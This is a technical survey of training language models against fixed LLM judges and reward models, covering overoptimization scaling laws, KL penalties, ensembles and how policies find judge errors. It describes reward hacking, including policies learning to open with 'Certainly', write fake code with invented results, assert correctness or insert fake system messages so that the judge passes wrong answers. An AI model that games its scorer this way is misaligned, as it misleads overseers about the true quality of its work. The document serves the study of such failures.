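# Optimizing against a fixed language-model judge, and the exploits it invites

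## Fixed judges, learned reward models and what it means to exploit one

Developers often train a language model, called the policy, on scores from a second model. The policy writes answers to prompts, the second model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In the classic version, the scorer is a learned reward model, which developers train specifically for this job, usually on human comparisons between answers. A cheaper option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to grade the answers and use the grades as the reward. A model used this way is an off-the-shelf judge. It is fixed if its weights and prompt stay the same while the policy trains.

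Fixed judges and learned reward models both make mistakes, and an answer that scores well by mistake shapes the policy exactly as much as one that deserves the same score. Which of the two gives more undeserved reward depends partly on how each produces its score and partly on what we mean by "more".

### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a cycle of sampling, scoring and updating. The policy generates one or more answers to each prompt in a batch, and the scorer assigns each answer a number. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's weights slightly, making answers that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The updated policy generates the answers for the next batch.

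Most developers also penalize drift by maximizing the score minus a constant times the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. In practice, they estimate the divergence from the sampled answers by averaging each answer's log-probability under the current policy minus its log-probability under the starting model. An answer that has become ten times as probable enters that average as ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

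A popular form of the update is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight scores 1 and the other seven score 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the answer that scored 1 gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. That answer gets the same advantage even if the judge scored it 1 by mistake. If all eight answers get the same score, their advantages are zero and they provide no training signal. A judge that overscores every answer by the same amount does no harm here, because subtracting the mean removes the excess, but a judge that misranks answers to the same prompt does.

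Even a small training run can require tens of thousands of scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 25,600 scored answers.

Scores can also steer a model's output without changing its weights. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to one prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. Rejection sampling goes further and fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes selection alongside refinement, in which the model reworks a failed answer until the scorer accepts it. In prompt optimization, an automatic procedure repeatedly rewrites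 the model's prompt and keeps the wording whose answers score best.

All of these optimize against the scorer, but to different degrees. Best-of-16 can only return one of 16 samples from the unchanged model. Training changes what the model tends to write, samples from the changed model, and can repeat this for thousands of rounds.

### Where the number comes from

To build a learned reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and have people, or another model, mark the better one. They then take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number, r, for any prompt and answer. The link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

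P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A outscores B by 2, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the network to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the labeller's choice. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. A score of 3.1 has no meaning by itself, and scores for answers to different prompts are not on a common scale.

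A prompted judge needs none of this. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, define an off-the-shelf model as one with pre-training or general instruction tuning but no fine-tuning for a specific downstream task. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, RLHF its counterpart with human feedback.) In the variant that they call direct RLAIF, the prompt asks the judge to rate an answer from 1 to 10. The judge, like any language model, assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the experimenters can read off how probable each of the ten grades is, rescale those probabilities to sum to one, and take the expected grade:

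score = sum over grades i from 1 to 10 of i × P(i)

Suppose the judge assigns an answer a probability of 0.5 for grade 9, 0.3 for grade 8 and 0.2 for grade 5. The score is 4.5 + 2.4 + 1.0 = 7.9. A last step maps the 1-to-10 scale onto −1 to 1, so 7.9 becomes 2 × (7.9 − 1)/9 − 1, or about 0.53.

The expected grade carries more information than the most probable one. Two answers may both have 9 as their most likely grade and still differ in expected grade. This finer signal helps the optimizer learn but may also be a weakness. Lambert cautions, without citing an experiment, that reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit a reward when it forms a smooth surface.

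Lee and colleagues criticized learned reward models for going "stale". Developers usually train a reward model on answers from the initial policy, and as the policy changes, its answers look less and less like those the reward model trained on. An off-the-shelf judge that has never trained on graded answers cannot go stale in this way, and in their experiments direct RLAIF did at least as well as training a reward model first. Such a judge can still be wrong about the unusual answers that a heavily optimized policy writes.

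A reward can also come from a prompt that shows the judge two answers and asks which is better. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Lee and colleagues, who used such comparisons to label training data, asked each question twice with the order reversed and averaged the results. Other prompts supply a rubric, a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric reward as a weighted sum of the judge's scores on each criterion. Lambert reproduces a template for generating rubrics for science questions. It calls for 7 to 20 items per question, with weights from 1 to 5 for things a good answer contains and −1 or −2 for common pitfalls.

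### Why developers use judges

A judge is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. Unit tests show whether code runs correctly, and comparing answers with a key is enough for most school mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor list what such checks don't cover: proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and "most of alignment". Liu and colleagues add that checking the final answer doesn't show where a long chain of reasoning went wrong.

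For tasks like these, the alternative to a judge is human labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a strong language model costs under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have the reverse. Noise tends to average out over thousands of updates, but a bias pushes in the same direction every time, so an optimizer can exploit it. This rule of thumb is no substitute for measurement, but it explains why a judge can agree with people quite well on ordinary answers and still be a poor thing to optimize.

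Leading laboratories now routinely use judges of some kind. The most explicit account is in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. DeepSeek uses rules or test cases where they can check a task. For other tasks, its engineers dropped conventional scalar reward models and built prompts with rubrics, which a "generative reward model" uses to evaluate the policy's output. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, used a related method. It trained Kimi K2 on a reward from self-critique, with rubrics and pairwise comparisons, and for Kimi K3 a judge writes a rubric and then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who were presenting a rival design, write that none of these reports states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, meaning whether answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the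 time.

DeepSeek uses the policy itself as the judge and trains both its judging and its answers with reinforcement learning, with a small set of human annotations. This makes its judge very different from a fixed, off-the-shelf one. The report calls the resulting scores "highly robust" but gives no measurement to support this. Because the judge isn't fixed, the best-documented recent case of a laboratory giving up scalar reward models is poor evidence for or against fixed judges.

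### Four distinctions

"Judge" and "reward model" are loose terms, and the literature often runs together four properties that can vary separately.

Whether a scorer was trained to score has little to do with whether the feedback comes from humans or AI. In the standard form of RLAIF, an off-the-shelf model labels pairs of answers, and developers then train a reward model on the labels. Only the reward model scores the policy's answers, and Lee and colleagues describe it as a distillation of the labeller. Some cases are borderline. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their own scorer with a plain prompted judge of about the same size, after fitting two calibration parameters for each on 1,024 labelled answers. Strictly speaking, this is training, but this kind of rescaling doesn't change how the judge ranks answers.

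A scorer may also be generative or discriminative. Liu and colleagues call a model generative if it writes a critique before giving the reward, and discriminative if it returns only a score. This distinction doesn't match the one between off-the-shelf judges and learned reward models. The direct RLAIF judge is off-the-shelf, but its grade comes straight from token probabilities with no written reasoning, which makes it discriminative. DeepSeek's reward model is generative even though it is trained.

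Some scorers get a reference answer along with the answer they score. Liu and colleagues treat the reference as optional extra input, but it changes the task considerably. A judge with a reference has to decide whether the two answers are equivalent, while a judge without one has to work out for itself whether the answer is right, so its errors depend on how hard the problem is for the judge.

Finally, the scorer may stay fixed or change during the run. Developers can periodically retrain a reward model on the latest policy's answers, which keeps it current but takes time. Shan and Shao describe EvoLM, a system in which the judge's weights are frozen but the rubric in its prompt evolves. That judge does not count as fixed, because the policy's target still changes.

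| Scorer | Trained to score? | Writes reasoning first? | Sees a reference answer? | Changes during the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry reward model | Yes, on preferences | No | No | Usually not |
| Direct RLAIF judge (Lee and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| Decision model (Agnihotri and Kapoor) | No, apart from calibration; its readout layer learned general decision making | No | No | No |
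| Generative reward model (*DeepSeek-V4*) | Yes, by reinforcement learning | Yes | Scores against a rubric | Yes |

An experiment that compares the first row with the last changes three or four things at once, so its result cannot be attributed to any one of them.

### What counts as exploiting a scorer

Training maximizes a proxy reward, a score that stands in for a gold reward, which is a more trusted measure of quality such as careful human judgment or an answer key. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy misspecified when it does not rank answers in the same order as the true objective. They attribute this to compressing many qualities into a single number, so that very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score.

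Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors rather than by doing the task better. Overoptimization is the stage at which more optimization still raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. Some authors merge the two; Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition that counts behavior as hacking only if the true reward falls. The distinction is useful because a policy can learn both to reason better and to pad its answers in the same run. The padding is reward hacking, even though the gold reward may rise throughout.

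Neither is the same as overfitting. According to Lambert, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy has become better at the proxy on both old and new prompts, and the problem is the proxy itself.

The claim that one scorer is "easier to exploit" than another could then mean at least four things, each measured differently.

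One measurement is how many errors the scorer makes before training begins. Experimenters can count how often it wrongly ranks or accepts answers from the untrained policy, or worthless answers written for the test. This is the easiest measurement and the most common, but its result depends heavily on which answers are chosen. Agnihotri and Kapoor's scorer was well calibrated over their full set of problems, but on the problems that the policy mostly failed, it gave an average probability of 0.28 that an answer was correct, when the true share was 0.17. Liu and colleagues warn that a scorer's accuracy on a benchmark may not match its usefulness for selecting answers or training a policy.

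Another measure of a scorer is how soon optimization finds its errors, usually counted in training steps, the n in best-of-n, or nats of KL divergence. A scorer with many errors may go unexploited for a long time if they concern answers that the policy rarely writes, while a single error on a common kind of answer can be found within a few batches.

A third is how far true quality falls once the policy has found an error. To measure this, the experimenter needs a gold reward and has to keep measuring after the peak, since quality typically rises before it falls. Some errors reduce quality only slightly, by making answers longer and somewhat more confident in tone, while others let the policy stop doing the task altogether.

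The last is how easily anyone notices the exploit. The proxy reward rises in both good runs and hacked ones, so the training curve alone can't distinguish them. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked every answer against an answer key during every run and logged the results, which let them compare score with correctness as the policy changed. The check had zero weight in the reward unless the answer key was itself the reward under test. The open-ended tasks for which developers most want judges have no answer key. Developers have to read the outputs instead, which works far better for some failures than for others. Lambert's examples range from repeated rare tokens, which anyone would spot, to verbose and confident answers that are no more helpful than before.

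These measures can easily disagree. One judge might give full marks to any answer with a certain stock opening, while another slightly overrates a confident tone. During training, the model learns to exploit the first error within hours, its answers turn to nonsense, and an engineer stops the run. The second error lowers quality slightly, and nobody notices it for months. The first judge was easier to exploit as measured by speed and depth of collapse, but the second judge's error is the one that reaches users.

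## How true quality rises and falls as the score is optimized

Human judgments are too expensive to supply the gold reward at every stage of optimization, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their experiments at OpenAI produced simple formulas for how true quality rises and then falls, and much of the later work on overoptimization tests or extends them. The formulas describe learned reward models, and only some of the reasoning behind them applies equally to a prompted judge.

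### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project to train models to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model's scores determined which answer counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

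Here the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so any difference between proxy and gold is the proxy's error. The experimenters shifted the scores so that the initial policy averages zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much messier. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, by proxy score, was a sponge, which scored 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. The best of 100 was a confused answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored 0.95 from the proxy and 0.55 from the gold model. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is clearly an imperfect substitute for a human judge.

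### Two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, in nats. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward, R, follows a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, a determines how fast quality improves at first, and b determines how strongly further optimization lowers it.

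For best-of-n, the usual formula for the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this is only an upper bound. If a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, selection can at most double the probability of either answer, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

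Setting the derivative of each gold-reward curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the derivative of ad − bd² is a − 2bd, so gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its divergence. For reinforcement learning, the derivative of ad − bd log d is a − b log d − b, so gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is bd. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is about 7.4 times the peak's divergence.

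The coefficients in this table are illustrative and don't come from any real model:

| Method | a | b | Divergence at peak | Gain at peak | Divergence at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4 nats | 1.00 | 16 nats |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.3125 | 2.6 nats | 0.80 | 10 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 20 nats | 1.79 | 148 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 | 55 nats |

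If true quality under best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, the peak comes at an n of about 147. Losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples per prompt, so hardly anyone using best-of-n will get that far, but reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

In each pair of rows, b rises by a quarter. The best-of-n peak falls from 4 nats to 2.6. The reinforcement-learning peak falls further, from 20 to 7.4, because its formula has the ratio a/b in an exponent. A developer would need a very good estimate of b to use the formula to decide when to stop training.

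The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement-learning one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They chose the reinforcement-learning formula because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, but its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

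Reinforcement learning's later peak, at 20 nats compared with 4 for best-of-n, does not mean that it is safer. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed. Some of these changes are unrelated to the reward but still add to the divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

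### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted proxies of every size, and only *b* changed, falling as the proxy grew. By the peak formula, a smaller *b* means that true quality peaks higher and after more optimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two terms to different kinds of error. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero. Selecting answers with a proxy score of x then gives an average gold score of

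x × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every proxy gain is real on average. Such noise makes quality improve more slowly than the proxy suggests, but can't make it fall. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" expects the fall to come mostly from the proxy becoming less accurate as optimization moves the answers away from its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

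More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct labels improved the gold score substantially, while training for four passes over the same labels did not improve it.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find a proxy's errors sooner. However, two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and both models are far weaker than current ones. The researchers also warned that their laws might break down for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its scorer.

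A KL penalty gave no benefit over stopping training early. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence, policies trained with and without it had the same gold reward. This result might depend heavily on the training settings.

Their formula can also be used to estimate what retraining the reward model might achieve. If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, and a and b stay constant, the gain becomes d(a − b log d + b log k). Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. This was a calculation rather than an experiment, but it is consistent with later work, cited by Wang and colleagues, on repeated rounds of human feedback, in which retraining slowed overoptimization, with smaller gains each time.

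### Later tests of the laws

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), have no separate reward model. DPO adjusts the policy itself to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven strengths of KL constraint. Their gold reward was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

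For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With loose constraints, models often did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, so the decline didn't come from repeating examples. The 1-billion-parameter models declined almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and the result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters.

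Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall in quality is therefore much better established than the exact shape of the curve.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the allowed divergence, they predict that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

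√(min(log M, K))

The argument treats the quality of each answer as a random draw from a normal distribution. The expected best of n draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), and selecting the best of n produces a divergence of about log n nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise quality by about √(2K) standard deviations. Labels impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so a scorer based only on the labels can at best pick the best of those. The lower of the two limits applies, and allowing more divergence beyond it brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization.

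To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish them at that size. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M, or to its square root, fitted far worse. When they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fits explained only around 95–96% of the variation.

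The achievable gain therefore grows extremely slowly with more labels. In the idealized formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. The experiment may not predict what happens in policy training, because it only selected and reweighted answers from a fixed pool. It also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit may have come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of labels.

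### When a KL penalty fails

If errors are largest far from the initial policy, a penalty for moving away from it can limit the damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it does depends on how common extreme errors are. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is light-tailed if extreme values become exponentially rare, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly.

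Suppose a policy changes one answer in a thousand to something that the reward model overrates by at least 1,000 points. Its average reward rises by about 1, and its divergence from the initial policy is roughly 0.001 × log(0.001/q), where q is how often the initial policy produced such answers. If the errors follow a power law under which q is one in a billion, the divergence is 0.014 nats. If they fall off exponentially, with q = exp(−1,000), it is about 1 nat. If the policy instead changes one answer in a million to something overrated by a million points, the divergence drops to 0.00003 nats under the power law but stays close to 1 nat under the exponential. When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence, while its average quality remains that of the initial model.

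If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, which has no upper limit in the model, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using random text, sampled answers and a search for high-scoring strings, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. Their theorem therefore implies that the decline in Gao's experiments shouldn't happen if errors are independent of quality, and they explain the decline by a lack of independence.

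Optimizing the score can do harm even when the scorer is right on average, if its error depends on an answer's true quality. In one example, the scorer rates very good and very bad answers accurately but makes random errors, averaging zero, on middling ones. Some middling answers therefore score far higher than they deserve, and the very highest scores go almost entirely to them instead of to excellent answers.

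### Several reward models at once

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one overrates may not be overrated by the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this idea in a version of Gao's set-up, with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human labellers. They trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The policy's reward was either the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for differences among the scores.

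In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, optimizing an ensemble's lowest score or its penalized average showed no overoptimization, and final gold reward was up to 75% higher than with a single proxy. Optimizing the plain average still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the penalized average reduced the decline in gold reward, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, preventing the decline took a KL penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

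These results look too optimistic for real preferences. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human labels for two of its three tasks and compared ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining helped more. On summarization with best-of-n, the win rate over the initial policy was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for a separately pretrained ensemble.

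Even so, policies found errors that every member of the ensemble shared. With a reward for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. No way of combining the scores helps here, because all the members make the same errors.

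Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging several scorers. If J scorers have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J). They are therefore equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent scorers. In a small test with models from three families, four scorers were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of scorers would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones.

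Disagreement among the scorers can't reveal an error they all share. If they all overrate confident answers by one point, their scores are the same as accurate scorers would give if confident answers really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality.

### What carries over to an untrained judge

Optimization favours answers that the reward model or judge overrates. With a trustworthy gold reward, an experimenter could fit the coefficients a and b for a judge just as for a reward model. The judge's size is an obvious counterpart to the reward model's size, but Gao's results don't guarantee the same trend for judges.

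True quality doesn't always rise before it falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true reward can change as best-of-n selection gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. An immediate fall is quite plausible when the judge wrongly scores answers that the policy already writes often, and some policies trained against judges have shown no initial gain.

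A fixed language-model judge has no counterpart to the number of labels, M. The theory of Aouad and colleagues assumes that all of a scorer's information about quality comes from its labels, so it predicts no gain for an untrained judge, which has M = 0. That prediction is wrong for a capable language model, which learned a lot about good answers before it was used as a judge. Because the judge isn't trained on labels, a developer who sees a judge-trained policy decline can't collect more comparisons or retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers without turning it into a learned reward model. The developer can still change the prompt, use a stronger model or combine several judges, but judges that learned from similar text may well share errors.

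Kwa and colleagues note that their catastrophic case cannot occur when the reward is bounded, and a judge that grades from 1 to 10 gives a bounded reward. But a policy can still converge on a single worthless answer that gets a 10. If the initial policy writes that answer with probability q, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of log(1/q) nats from the initial policy. For a one-in-a-million answer that is 13.8 nats, less than the 20 nats at the first illustrative reinforcement-learning peak above.

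The gold standard is harder to apply to an off-the-shelf judge. Gao's proxy is trained on the gold model's own labels, so we can fairly count every disagreement as the proxy's mistake. An off-the-shelf judge was not trained on those labels, so some of its disagreements with the gold model may reflect different preferences or the gold model's mistakes.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges that compared two stories at a time. They then rated the stories with a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes, using Elo scores, which are calculated from wins and losses as in chess. With a 4-billion-parameter judge trained to reason before its verdict, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. With an untrained version of the same judge, the rating never reached 803 but ended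 higher, at 542. The trained judge had an advantage on this measure because it had learned from the gold model's labels.

Other results suggest that the gold model also had blind spots. At the point where one policy's gold rating was highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold model also generally rated policies higher when their judges had given a verdict directly than when their judges had reasoned first. When Raychev and colleagues used a much larger model to compare the two kinds of policy in two settings, it chose the policy trained by the direct-verdict judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance, though this model also belonged to the same family as all the others in the study.

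A gold standard that shares the proxy's flaws makes optimization look safer than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the same policies in two ways. Quality declined somewhat under reinforcement learning when measured by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and declined more when measured by PaLM 2, a general-purpose model prompted to compare answers. Experiments on prompted judges need a different kind of gold standard, because a second prompted judge is the one most likely to share their errors. They still usually use a strong language model, such as GPT-4 for Rafailov and colleagues and gpt-oss-120b in a more recent experiment.

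An unrelated gold standard can mislead in the other direction. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single gold standard looks exactly like an error shared by all the scorers under test, so their own figure of 1.5 may be too low. They recommend two gold standards that work by different mechanisms, such as an answer key and a separate judge. On school mathematics problems, two held-out models from different families ranked answers somewhat similarly, with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so the choice of held-out model could determine whether the same policy seemed to improve or get worse.

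## How training finds a judge's errors

A judge's error can influence training only if the policy writes an answer of the kind the judge overrates and the judge accepts it. The optimizer then makes similar answers more common.

When a judge scores each answer 1 or 0, how often it rewards a given kind of worthless answer depends on two quantities. Propensity is how often the policy produces such answers before training starts, and the false-positive rate is the share of them that the judge accepts. The product of the two is the exposure. Multiplying the exposure by the number of samples in a training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

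Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. About 1% of them only assert that they are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those, so they earn 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3 rewards per step. Another 3% consist of a single punctuation mark, and the judge accepts 60% of those, which earns 4.6 rewards per step. The policy should learn the punctuation pattern first, even though the judge accepts it less often. Each reward also makes the pattern a little more frequent, which widens the gap. Someone who tested only the judge would have expected the assertions to be the bigger problem, because the test wouldn't show how often the policy writes each kind of answer.

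### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

If a judge errs at random, no kind of wrong answer earns more than any other, and the policy has nothing to exploit. Suppose such a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A correct answer still earns 0.7 more on average than a wrong one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that such errors mostly weaken the learning signal. In this example, the signal falls to 70% of its full strength. In one experiment they review, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. Tolerance varies between models, and a Llama model collapsed when rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions.

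Errors tied to a feature of the answer can do far more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract long decimals. Their verifier was correct except that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With "Certainly" as the word, the share of correct answers levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct verifier. With "python", it fell below 1%.

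Models used the two words differently. They learned to open with "Certainly" and then solve the problem normally, until nearly every answer passed and the rewards no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. To include "python", they wrote code-like text with an invented result. Egashira and colleagues use the term conditional advantage for how much better or worse than average the answers containing a trigger actually are. Frequent triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative, and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage became rarer and did no harm.

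The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the truth, and training plateaued. When it accepted only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse. One-sided errors probably push the policy steadily toward over- or underestimating.

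### Predicting the first exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit first. Their policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and each judge compared the policy's answer with a reference. They chose 14 patterns known to fool such judges, none of which contains any real mathematics. The patterns included stray symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness, fake system messages, and reasoning openers such as "Thought process:". In an earlier experiment, such openers had come to make up nearly all of a policy's output.

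The original policy hardly ever wrote these patterns. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 answers, which would produce less than 0.03 rewards per step even if the judge accepted them all. The researchers so raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They made three starting policies this way, rotating the patterns so that each had a share of 0.3% in one policy, 1.2% in another and 4% in the third. The same judge, with the same false-positive rates, then scored policies with different propensities.

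To measure false-positive rates, the researchers submitted one type of string per pattern to seven judges on 471 problems. They then ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps each, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test answers that used it and passed the judge despite being wrong had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

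Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in only two, and in five it ranked first on neither measure.

False-positive rates did better at the easier task of separating the patterns that policies exploited from those they didn't. When one pattern of each kind was compared across the 24 core runs, exposure ranked the exploited pattern higher 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate alone did so 94% of the time. Many patterns had a false-positive rate of about zero, which made them easy to rule out. Ranking by the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was right only 38% of the time, worse than guessing.

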